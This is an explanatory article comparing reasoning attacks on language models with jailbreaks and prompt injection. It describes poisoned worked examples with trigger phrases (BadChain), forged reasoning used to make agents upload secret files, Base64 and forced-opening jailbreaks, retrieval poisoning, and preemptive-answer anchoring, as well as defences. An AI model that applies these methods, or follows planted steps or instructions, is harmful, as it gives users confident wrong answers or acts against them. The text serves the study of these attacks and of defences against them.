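# Adversarial attacks on language model reasoning, compared with jailbreaks and prompt injection

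## How a model reasons in text, and where an attacker can reach it

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Attacks on these models have different aims. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it came from its user or operator. A reasoning attack is meant to make a model's reasoning reach a wrong answer, or run needlessly long, on a legitimate task.

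A user who asks for a loan repayment schedule and gets a wrong figure with tidy-looking working may be the victim of a reasoning attack, even though neither the question nor the reply contains anything forbidden. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) distinguishes two aims: inference result manipulation, which makes the answer wrong, and inference length manipulation, which changes how long the model reasons. Length matters because providers charge for reasoning by the token. In *BadThink* (2025), for instance, a planted trigger lengthens the model's reasoning, which raises the bill.

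### One stream, divided by tags

The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows each speaker's messages in separate boxes. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the contents of this sequence as system instructions, user messages, earlier dialogue, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. Role tags mark where each message begins and ends and what kind of source it came from.

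Role names vary between suppliers. OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run), has five roles. In order of priority when instructions conflict, they are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Each assistant message goes into one of three channels. "Analysis" holds the reasoning, "final" holds the answer for the user, and "commentary" mostly holds tool calls.

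A weather example in the same guide shows how much text surrounds a single question. The stream opens with a system message that states the date and how much effort to spend on reasoning. A developer message then lists the functions the model may call, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco in a single line. The model writes in the analysis channel that it needs the weather function, and calls it. The application runs the function, adds the result to the stream under the tool role, and sends the whole stream back, including the earlier reasoning, so that the model can continue.

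Tags are meant to show how much authority a passage has. In the intended scheme, as Ye and colleagues describe it, a model should use text under the tool tag but never obey it, and should trust and act on text under the tag for its own reasoning. But the application assigns the roles, not the model, and OpenAI (2024) described the user role as a catch-all for data as well as for end users' input, so a contract from a stranger can carry the same tag as the question about it. Models also do not reliably follow the tags, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style often matters more than the tag.

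### Why an early slip reaches the answer

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that these steps can improve a model's answers. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it was given an example that showed only the answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, written steps more than doubled the score of the largest models they tested.

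The same steps can carry a mistake forward. For example, suppose a bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and splits the rest evenly between 2 shelters. The correct working is 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 70 = 26, then 26 ÷ 2 = 13. If the first line is 12 × 8 = 86 instead, the next two become 86 − 70 = 16 and 16 ÷ 2 = 8, and each shelter gets 8 rolls instead of 13. A reader who checks only the last two lines will find no error, because their arithmetic is correct given the wrong starting number.

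A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, including text it wrote itself. If q is the query and r₁, r₂, … , r_T are the reasoning steps, the model draws step t from the distribution P(r_t | q, r₁, … , r_{t−1}) and then draws the answer a from P(a | q, r₁, … , r_T). A wrong r₁ is therefore part of the input to every later step and to the answer. The same is true of an r₁ that someone else wrote, if it is placed where the model's own first step would be. *Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its attack on this dependence, because an error placed early can propagate through the steps that follow.

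Wei and colleagues ran two checks on LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, to test whether it uses the steps it writes. When the reasoning came after the answer, the score was about the same as with no reasoning. It was also about the same when the model wrote only a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation without any content. So the benefit came from what the steps said and from the model writing them before it answered.

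They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly right, but a minor error, such as a miscalculation or one missing step, made the answer wrong. Of 50 solutions with right answers, 48 had sound reasoning and 2 reached the answer by coincidence.

A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning, for example by going back to a number that looks wrong, and newer models do this often. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to reasoning in the Claude models, describes a process of checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail. Researchers need to measure how often a model recovers from a planted error, for each model and each kind of error.

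### Prompted, trained and hidden reasoning

In 2022, models reasoned in steps because the prompt made them do so. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways to do this. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model imitates their form. Zero-shot prompting replaces the examples with a short phrase such as "Let's think step by step". An attack that works by tampering with the examples therefore can't be used on a zero-shot prompt.

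A reasoning model is one whose developer trained it to produce a long chain of thought before answering, without needing a special phrase in the prompt. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Wang and colleagues point out that such models have no obvious structural difference from ordinary chat models, and that developers build them by training chat models further. For DeepSeek-R1, much of this training was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model whenever a simple program could confirm that its answer was correct. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a single problem can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A longer chain gives an error more room to spread, but also gives the model more room to catch it. It also lets an attacker who only wants to run up costs run up a much larger bill.

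Access to the chain of thought depends on the model and the provider. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read it in the analysis channel, although OpenAI advises against showing it to end users. For its hosted models, OpenAI returns at most a summary but charges for the full text. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot see. Anthropic never returns the raw text either. It returns a summary written by a different model or, by default on most recent Claude models, no reasoning text. When OpenAI began hiding the raw reasoning with o1 in 2024, Willison objected in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers who run a complex prompt need to see how the model evaluated it. His objection was about transparency, but it also applies to security, because a user who cannot see where the reasoning went wrong can judge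 only by the answer.

### Where an attacker can write

Peng and colleagues write a query as q = [I, D, p], where I is the instruction to solve the problem, D the worked examples and p the problem. With no examples in D, the query is zero-shot. Hostile text can go in any of these three parts, and real products add three more places: the material a model retrieves, the start of its reply, and the data its supplier trained it on. The table lists who normally writes in each place and who else could plausibly reach it. "Platform" means any company that stands between the user and the model and assembles the requests, whether it built the application or only resells access.

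| Entry point | Who ordinarily writes it | Who else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The user | The platform; an outside author, if the user pastes in someone else's text |
| Worked examples | The platform or the user | An outside author whose examples they copied |
| The instruction | The platform | The user, where the product lets users set instructions |
| Retrieved content and tool output | Outside authors: of web pages, emails, files | The platform, which passes it on |
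| The start of the model's reply | The model; the platform, where the supplier allows it | An intermediary between the platform and the supplier |
| Training data | The model supplier | An outside author whose text the supplier collects |

The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but more often the victim in a reasoning attack, because few people want a wrong answer to their own question. However, a user might well have a motive to attack when someone else relies on the output or pays for it. Examples are a job applicant whose letter goes through automated screening and a visitor to a free chatbot whose operator pays for its use.

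Outside authors have the least control but the widest reach. Someone who publishes a web page cannot see the user's question, change the instruction, or know which model will read the page. But publishing costs almost nothing and requires no access to anyone's account.

A platform that sits between users and a model can alter nearly everything. Peng and colleagues consider a malicious provider that runs such a platform and manipulates the model's input. They argue that it has reason to target the reasoning instead of overwriting the answer, because users easily notice a changed final answer, whereas a wrong answer at the end of coherent reasoning looks like the model's own.

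How much a platform can alter a model's reasoning depends on who runs the model. The most direct method is prefill, text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it as a convenience, for example to force a reply into a fixed data format. Claude 4.6 and later models now reject any request that contains a prefilled reply. Anthropic also sends out each block of reasoning with an encrypted signature and checks the signature when the block comes back, so a platform should not be able to rewrite Claude's reasoning between tool calls. These measures don't protect users of a platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the platform assembles the token stream itself and can put any text under any tag, including the analysis channel.

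Model suppliers can use a slower method, planting a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors aimed at reasoning, defines them by their use of triggers to misguide the thinking process itself. *DarkMind* (2025) deals with customised models, which suppliers other than large laboratories can adapt from existing models and offer to others. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), an attacker can also plant a backdoor without training, by slipping a trigger into some of the worked examples in the prompt, while the model's ordinary performance stays the same.

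### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its weights or gradients (which measure how a small change in the input would change the output). Most customers of a commercial model have only this access. Researchers often test under the same limit. In *BadChain* (2024), for example, three of the four target models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM2, were available only through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a hosted model.

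The term "black-box" covers very different attackers. Ye and colleagues allow theirs one message and no revisions after seeing the result, which is roughly the position of someone who has hidden text in a web page. They also call this zero-shot, meaning that the attacker gets no practice runs, not that the prompt has no worked examples. A platform with black-box access can send thousands of trial requests and keep whatever works. The term also describes only what the attacker can see, not which parts of the stream the attacker can write to, which is often more important for reasoning attacks.

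Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For attacks meant to cause wrong answers, researchers usually measure it on the questions a model answers correctly without the attack. Peng and colleagues define the rate as the proportion of originally correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without an attack and 50 correctly under attack. The attack didn't cause all 50 wrong answers, because the model got 20 questions wrong without it. Suppose also that 32 of the 80 correct answers became wrong, while 2 of the 20 wrong answers became correct by chance. Accuracy has dropped by 30 points, and the attack success rate is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%. Even that rate may overstate the attack's effect, because many models give slightly different answers each time. If rerunning those 80 questions without the attack produces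 4 wrong answers, the no-attack baseline is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%, and the attack accounts for about 35 of the 40 points.

Harmless changes to a prompt can move results by far more than 5 points. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the worked examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on one classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%. The effect is not universal, since their own arithmetic results changed little when the examples were reordered. But a researcher who swaps in poisoned examples should also test harmless replacements, because the swap alone may cause some of the damage.

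The baseline also depends on the attacker's goal. The arithmetic attacks in *BadChain* try to make the model answer with 2.1 times the correct value, a mistake it would hardly ever make without an attack. If any wrong answer counts as success, the baseline is the model's ordinary error rate.

Models also differ in how often the simplest version of an attack works on them. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and in 0–2% on every other model. Adding forged reasoning to the command raised success to between 56% and 70% on all of them. The forgery accounts for nearly all of that success rate on the other models, and for 30 to 44 percentage points of it on gpt-oss-20b.

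## How reasoning attacks differ from jailbreaks and prompt injection

A shared notation makes it easier to compare the aims of jailbreaks, prompt injections and reasoning attacks. The query q consists of the platform's instructions s, the user's message u, and any text x from outside sources, such as a web page or an email. The model returns an output o, made up of reasoning R and an answer a. A prime marks anything the attack has altered, so u′ is an altered user message.

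### What each attacker maximises

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, start from "restricted behaviors", the things a developer has trained a model to avoid. (A different Wei led the 2022 study of chain-of-thought prompting.) They define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a request for restricted behaviour by submitting a modified version of the request. If H is the set of on-topic replies to a request the model would normally refuse, the attacker's problem is:

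> choose u′ to maximise P(o′ ∈ H | s, u′)

This formula does not limit how strange u′ may look. One of their jailbreaks encodes the request in Base64, which turns ordinary text into an apparently random string of letters and digits. The attacker is the user, so there is no one else in the conversation to hide the string from. In their study, the attacker can only use the chat window and cannot edit the system prompt or earlier messages.

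Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve, and so affects another person's session without ever having access to it. If Z is the set of outputs that carry out the attacker's task, the problem becomes:

> choose x′ to maximise P(o′ ∈ Z | s, u, x′)

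Here s and u have no prime because the attacker cannot change them. The task could be to forward an email, recommend a scam website or insert an advertisement. The attacker can put x′ on a web page. Greshake and colleagues found that such instructions worked on the chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar even when the visitor could not see them. An attacker can also send x′ in an email that an assistant will process, or insert it into a snippet that people copy from a website and paste into a chat. The pasted text becomes part of the user's own message, so x′ has to mean text that an outsider wrote, wherever it appears.

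For a wrong-answer attack, let a* be the correct answer to the user's question. The attacker's problem has two conditions attached:

> choose q′ to maximise P(a′ ≠ a* | q′), subject to a*(q′) = a*(q) and diff(R, R′) ≤ δ

The condition a*(q′) = a*(q) means that the altered query has the same correct answer as the original. The function diff measures how far the reasoning differs from what the model would normally write, and δ is the largest difference the attacker can make without someone noticing. The prime applies to the whole of q because the attacker may write in any part of the query within reach. Peng and colleagues give a similar objective, in which diff covers both narrative structure and meaning. Their objective requires an answer different from the one the model would have given, and they use the correct answer only when counting successes.

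An attacker who wants to run up costs would instead maximise the expected length of R′. The attacker would do best to leave the answer correct, because a wrong one could draw attention to the attack.

### One word problem, attacked in two ways

Suppose a teacher uploads a worksheet that someone else wrote and asks a model to solve the problem on it: "A library buys 18 boxes of 20 bookmarks, keeps 24 bookmarks and shares the rest equally among 8 schools. How many does each school get?" The correct working is 18 × 20 = 360, then 360 − 24 = 336, then 336 ÷ 8 = 42.

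The worksheet's author can turn it into a prompt injection by adding an instruction to skip the problem and write a poem about libraries. The attack works if the teacher gets a poem. The author doesn't need to know that the answer is 42, and the teacher can see at once that something has gone wrong.

In a reasoning attack, the author leaves the problem unchanged and prints an incorrect first step of a solution underneath it: 18 × 20 = 320. If the model continues from that line, it will write 320 − 24 = 296 and 296 ÷ 8 = 37. The teacher gets the kind of reply they expected, with neat working and a believable number. The attack fails if the model recalculates the first line, which is not hard to do.

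The author could also get the answer 37 by changing the 18 boxes to 16. The model would then write 16 × 20 = 320 and continue as before. But 37 is the correct answer to the altered question, so the model has made no mistake, and a model that reasons perfectly would give the same answer. The condition a*(q′) = a*(q) excludes this case. The change may still harm the teacher, but it is data tampering.

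The bookmark problem cannot serve as a jailbreak target, because a model has no reason to refuse it. Wei and colleagues built their larger test set of 317 requests by keeping only those that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer, which would have excluded this problem. Their scoring could not detect the attack either, because they sorted replies into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases without checking accuracy, so 42 and 37 would both count as on-topic. They also separate jailbreaks from the older literature on adversarial examples, because jailbreaks "elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors". Someone could hide a forbidden request inside a maths problem, but the target would then be the request, and the answer to the maths would not matter.

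The author could also add a line that tells the model to answer 37. This would be both a prompt injection, because an outsider's text instructs the model, and a reasoning attack, because the goal is a wrong answer. It would probably be a clumsy reasoning attack, since the model might mention the instruction in its reply or give 37 with working that leads to 42.

### Who attacks, who suffers and what evidence remains

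The table compares typical cases. "Injection" here means the indirect kind.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Wrong-answer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attacker | The user | An outside author | An outside author, a platform or a model supplier |
| Usual victim | The developer, or people whom the forbidden content could harm | The user, or the company that runs the application | Anyone who relies on the answer |
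| Permitted changes | The user's own messages, however odd they look | Outside text only | Any part of the query within reach, if the correct answer stays the same and the output looks normal |
| Success | An on-topic reply to a request the model would refuse | The model carries out the attacker's task | A correct answer becomes wrong |
| Does measuring success require a known correct answer? | No | No, unless the attacker's task is to cause a wrong answer | Yes |
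| What a defender can look for | Forbidden content in the request or the reply | Commands in outside text; actions the user didn't ask for | Errors in the working; an answer that differs from an independent solution |

The clearest difference is that detecting a wrong-answer attack requires knowing the correct answer. Researchers can measure these attacks because their test questions come with answer keys. The teacher has no answer key, and might not have asked the model if she had one. But a user whose assistant has forwarded a private email can find it in the sent folder, and a developer can read a jailbroken reply and see that the model should have refused.

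The attacks also cause different kinds of harm. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, describes the most common risk from jailbreaking as a "screenshot attack", in which someone gets a model to write something embarrassing and publishes the result. He argues that the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do, and is serious when the application can read private data and use tools. The harm from a wrong answer caused by a reasoning attack depends on how people use the answer. A wrong number of bookmarks is trivial, but the same error in a drug dose could injure someone, even if the model has no access to tools.

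### Why refusal training and filters have little to catch

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues give two explanations for the failures of refusal training, and both assume that the attacker has to get past a refusal.

Researchers call one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions and continue text naturally, and these goals can conflict. In one attack, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in training text, so the model becomes unlikely to refuse. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a plain "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful replies.

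Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of its training, so it can understand harmful requests in some formats, such as Base64, where it never learned to refuse them. The attacks they based on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of their test prompts, including all 32 in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Researchers still use both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques that the model can resist individually.

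Neither explanation applies to the bookmark problem. Solving it is both helpful and safe, so the two objectives don't compete. The attack also doesn't need an unfamiliar kind of input. A model with perfect refusal training could still answer 37, and training it to refuse such problems would make it less useful to teachers without fixing the error.

Filters for harmful content have the same limitation. They check the request, the reply or both for dangerous or offensive material, but the worksheet contains none, and neither does a reply that gives the wrong number of bookmarks.

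A filter that checks outside text for embedded commands depends heavily on the examples its developer chose. Willison warns that a product sold as an injection detector may have been trained only on jailbreaks. It might then block a request for dangerous instructions disguised as a bedtime story, but let through an email that asks an assistant to send the latest sales figures to a stranger. The email's wording is harmless in itself, and many users send their assistants similar requests. The line 18 × 20 = 320 is even harder for such a filter to detect, because it doesn't ask the model to do anything.

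Models' own resistance to injections may have the same weakness. Ye and colleagues argue that it relies mainly on recognising attacks from training, and they cite evidence that models detect injections through shallow cues such as matching words. If so, a model would flag a false equation only if the equation resembled an attack from training.

This argument is based on what the filters check and doesn't establish a miss rate for any particular product. Some reasoning attacks contain an instruction or a repeated phrase that a filter could learn. But filters are unreliable even against the attacks they are meant to stop. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison discusses, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. Their attacks adapted over many attempts and got past most of the defences more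 than 90% of the time, although the designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Because detection is unreliable, some security researchers prefer to limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison largely endorses, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of three properties until detection becomes reliable: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside world. An assistant that only solves worksheets has just the first property, so it complies with the rule, but it can still give the teacher a wrong answer.

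Willison's own "dual LLM" design has a similar gap. It gives tools to one model, which never reads outside text, and leaves that reading to a second model without tools. When the user asks for a summary of an email, the second model writes it and the application displays it, while the first model handles only a label that stands for the summary. This should prevent instructions in a malicious email from reaching the model with tools. But if the email misleads the second model, the application still shows the user the wrong summary.

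Willison treats applications without private data or tools as low-risk, and his example of the worst outcome is a translation program that starts talking like a pirate. Greshake and colleagues are more concerned about the harm a wrong answer can do. They describe attackers who prompt a model to give arbitrarily wrong summaries of documents or emails, and they expect people to believe the summaries because models sound confident and seem impartial. They argue that the risk rises when the information is hard to verify, for instance because it is in a foreign language or spread over a long document. Their view is a better guide to reasoning attacks, since the attacker needs nothing from the model except an answer that the user believes.

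A defence would therefore have to check the reasoning itself. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For wrong answers, that would require a checker that can solve the problem independently. A pocket calculator can catch an error such as 18 × 20 = 320, but checking a long legal analysis may take as much work as writing it. Who runs the check also matters, because a malicious platform of the kind Peng and colleagues describe could skip it.

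### Disagreements over the names

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, and a poorly written program pastes them into its own command. So by his definition, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. He uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the models themselves.

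Under this definition, an injection doesn't need an attacker. In 2024 someone connected a chatbot to the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it for the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil because its search had retrieved release notes containing an example command with instructions for a model to pretend to be one. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection.

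Many people use "prompt injection" more loosely. Willison writes in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that readers who had never heard of SQL injection assumed the term meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he would call jailbreaking. Researchers' usage varies too. Greshake and colleagues apply the term both to planted instructions and to users who get around a model's content restrictions. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the HackAPrompt attack competition, writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) that he used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He changed his mind after an online discussion that included Willison and Greshake, and now uses "injection" for overriding a developer's instructions and "jailbreaking" for bypassing a model's safety mechanisms.

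Two widely used reference lists keep the broader meaning and classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to the security company Pillar Security. One is published by OWASP, a non-profit that lists software risks, and the other is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Ye and colleagues take a middle position, counting a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message imitates a source with more authority, for example by posing as the system prompt. A jailbreak that relies on Base64 would fall outside their definition.

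None of these schemes has a settled place for wrong answers. *Jailbroken* defines restricted behaviour as behaviour that a model's training has taught it to avoid, and one of its examples is inventing personal details about the model itself. Developers of reasoning models reward correct answers during training, so the definition, taken literally, could make a wrong maths answer a jailbreak. But the term would then lose its most useful feature, which is that researchers can test for a jailbreak by checking that the model refuses the plain request and answers the modified one. That test doesn't work for a maths problem because the model answers both versions.

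Surveys also classify these attacks differently. Wang and colleagues discuss jailbreaks under safety, which they take to concern harmful content, and put inputs that elicit false answers under robustness. They treat overthinking, which is closer to what an attacker exploits to run up costs, as a special case of robustness. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* groups attacks by the stage at which they occur. It lists BadChain among attacks on training, although BadChain changes only the prompt.

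### One broad category or three

The argument for putting these attacks in a single category is that they work in similar ways. All of them add text to the model's context, where it cannot reliably tell which parts to trust. They can also exploit the model's tendency to continue from the text already there. A model is unlikely to refuse once its answer has an enthusiastic opening, just as it is likely to reach a wrong total when the first line of a calculation is false. Some techniques serve several goals. Ye and colleagues, for instance, used forged reasoning both to obtain forbidden content and to hijack agents.

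The attack types also overlap in products. Willison points out that many chat applications put some of their safety rules in a system prompt, which the application joins to the user's text. An injection that overrides the system prompt can then work as a jailbreak. He adds that jailbreaking techniques can sometimes defeat defences against injection, particularly those that use another model to spot attacks. A security team that works from one broad list of attacks is less likely to overlook such combinations.

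The argument for three categories is practical. Pillar Security accepts that the broad classification is simpler and has some logic, but argues that it can hide differences that matter to people who choose tools or design controls. A buyer who reads "prompt injection protection" on a product page can't tell which attacks the product covers. Each category also needs a different test: jailbreak tests need requests that the model refuses, injection tests need tasks that the user didn't ask for, and tests for wrong answers need questions with an answer key. A team that ran only the first two could approve the worksheet assistant without checking whether a planted line can change its answers.

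The case for separate categories is stronger, as long as people name the route and the goal separately. "Injection" mainly describes how the attacker's text reaches the model, while "jailbreak" and "wrong-answer attack" describe what the attacker wants. A line on the worksheet that orders the model to answer 37 is then both an injection and a wrong-answer attack. The team can look for the command with one tool and check the arithmetic with another.

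Some cases are still hard to classify. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* describes PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker plants passages in the collection of documents that a model searches. One part of each passage makes the search likely to retrieve it for a chosen question, and another part leads the model to a chosen false answer, such as that Bill Gates is the chief executive of Apple. The attack arrives through retrieved text and aims for a wrong answer, but the passage need not contain a command, and the model may reason correctly from what it has read. The false answer is correct if the user asked what the documents state, as 37 was for the worksheet with 16 boxes. But if the user asked who runs Apple, the correct answer hasn't changed, so the attack meets the condition a*(q′) = a*(q).

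## Attacks tied to one setting: planted examples, answer-first instructions and trained-in triggers

PoisonedRAG works only on a model that searches documents the attacker can add to. Several of the best-known reasoning attacks also depend on a particular setting. BadChain needs a prompt with worked examples, preemptive answer attacks need a model that answers before it reasons, and backdoors need a model or instructions that the attacker helped make.

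### A poisoned worked example

BadChain poisons the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. Suppose one example asks how much a café earns when it sells 15 teas at £2 and 10 coffees at £3. The working is 15 × 2 = 30, 10 × 3 = 30 and 30 + 30 = 60. The attacker adds a rare phrase to the end of the question, adds a final step to the working that cites the phrase and multiplies the result by 2.1, and changes the answer to 126. The attacker alters some of the other examples in the same way and leaves the rest unchanged.

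A user then asks what 8 train tickets cost at £5 each, and the model should answer 40. But if the attacker has also added the rare phrase to the user's question, the model is likely to work out 40, multiply it by 2.1 and answer 84. In symbols, a normal example is a question q, steps x₁ to x_M and an answer a. The poisoned version is q + t, x₁ to x_M, x*, ã, where t is the trigger phrase, x* is the extra step and ã is the resulting false answer.

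The attack succeeds mainly because of the extra step, x*. *BadChain* compares it with two versions of an earlier attack, which add the trigger and change the answer but leave out x*. Neither version succeeded in more than 18.3% of cases on any model or task. Without x*, the changed answer contradicts the reasoning above it, so the examples don't show the model a rule to copy. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase in the full attack, it usually described the phrase as a signal for an extra operation. When x* was left out, it replied that the phrase had no significant role.

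The original tests covered four models, all now several generations old, and six sets of questions. Three sets were mathematical problems, two were common-sense questions, and one required the model to join the last letters of several words. For multiple-choice questions, the target answer was the letter after the correct one, and for true-or-false questions it was the opposite of the correct answer. Average success rates were 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama2.

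These averages mainly measure how often a model included the planted step, whether or not the rest of its reasoning was right. *BadChain* also gives a stricter rate, the share of questions on which the model reached the exact target answer. With a phrase trigger on MATH, a set of competition problems, the two rates were 95.3% and 47.7% for GPT-4, and 89.1% and 6.7% for Llama2. A model must first solve the problem to reach the target answer, and Llama2 could solve only about a third of these problems without an attack. The 97% can't be compared directly with results that report the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, because neither rate measures that.

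Generating several solutions and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, removes many random errors but doesn't help much against BadChain. In tests with ten solutions per question, BadChain did at least as well as it did against a single solution in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger type. All ten solutions start from the same poisoned examples, so the most common answer still tends to be wrong.

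### What BadChain needs, and why it shows

The attacker has to control both the worked examples and the user's question. *BadChain* suggests that a dishonest prompt-writing service could do this, as could someone who intercepts messages by compromising a chatbot. The rare phrase at the end of the question doesn't trigger the attack in a zero-shot prompt, because there are no worked examples to teach the model to multiply when the phrase appears.

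BadChain also works much less well with only one poisoned example. *DarkMind* reran it that way and reported a success rate of 10% on arithmetic and common-sense questions, compared with 97% in the original paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 10% counts target answers and the 97% mostly counts planted steps. *DarkMind* was also testing a rival to its own attack. Still, the original target-answer rates on GPT-4 ranged from 47% to 96%, so the drop is large on that measure too.

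The trigger's position can matter as much. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, a non-word trigger succeeded 97% of the time at the end of the question, where the poisoned examples had it, but only 6% of the time in the middle and 10% at the beginning. On the common-sense and last-letter tasks, it worked in all three positions. A platform that assembles the prompt can put the trigger anywhere. Someone who has written only the examples depends on users to type it, and they won't type a rare phrase. Users would type a common word more often, but *DarkMind* reports that BadChain reached its target in only 52% of cases on GPT-4o when the trigger was an ordinary word.

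The planted step is also easy to spot in the reply. *DarkMind* prints a BadChain solution to a problem about strawberry jam. The children have 70 strawberries, which make 10 jars, and they sell the jars at $4 each for $40. A final line mentions the rare phrase and doubles the total to $80, although nothing in the problem calls for doubling. Someone who reads the whole solution will probably notice that line, but if the product hides the reasoning, the user sees only the $80. Peng and colleagues use BadChain as a comparison when they measure how often a detector notices an attack.

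The researchers tried two defences of their own. "Shuffle" puts the steps within each worked example in a random order, and "Shuffle++" scrambles the words of all the steps together. Both are meant to break the link between the planted step and the false answer. The table gives results for GPT-4 with the non-word trigger. Accuracy is measured with clean examples.

| | GSM8K: attack success | GSM8K: accuracy | StrategyQA: attack success | StrategyQA: accuracy |
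|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.0% | 91.2% | 99.1% | 82.8% |
| Shuffle | 37.7% | 83.6% | 48.7% | 81.1% |
| Shuffle++ | 0.4% | 53.5% | 0.7% | 79.0% |

*BadChain* concludes that neither defence is effective overall. That is fair for arithmetic, where Shuffle++ stops the attack but reduces the model's accuracy by more than a third. But on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false common-sense questions, Shuffle++ almost eliminates the attack and reduces accuracy by less than four points.

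Deleting the examples is simpler than scrambling them, and a reasoning model can work without them. But they must be deleted after the attacker's last edit, so deletion gives no protection when the platform is the attacker.

### When the answer comes first

Xu and colleagues described preemptive answer attacks in 2024, which get a model to state an answer before it reasons. One version, UPA, changes only the order, so the model gives its own answer and then explains it. The other, MPA, also supplies a false answer.

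In the bookmark problem, where each school should get 42, UPA forces the model to write an answer before it has multiplied 18 by 20. It may guess correctly, especially on a problem this easy. Under MPA, the answer 37 is already in place when the working starts. The model can then calculate correctly and contradict that answer, or produce steps that lead to 37, for example by writing 18 × 20 = 320.

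UPA reverses the usual order of sampling. The model draws the answer from P(a | q) and then the reasoning from P(R | q, a), so the reasoning comes too late to improve the answer and can be distorted by it. According to *Rethinking Reasoning*, Xu and colleagues' main finding is that later reasoning becomes anchored to the early answer, even when that answer is wrong.

In Wei and colleagues' check on LaMDA, reasoning written after the answer brought no benefit. UPA could therefore cancel most of what such a model gains from a chain of thought just by putting the answer first, without introducing any false statements.

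A model then writes reasoning that supports its answer, partly because explanations that follow a stated answer usually support it in the text the model learned from. There is also evidence that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model's internal values at the last token before the chain of thought begins. They conclude that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer at that point. If so, some of the reasoning that follows justifies an answer already chosen, even without an attack.

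*post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes an experiment that changed the early answer of Gemma-2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google. The researchers used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal values while it runs. This changed both the final answer and the reasoning, and when the researchers steered the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false facts to support that answer. The experiment is indirect evidence about preemptive answer attacks, which work through text instead of internal values, but it shows that a model can construct an argument for a conclusion it didn't reach by reasoning.

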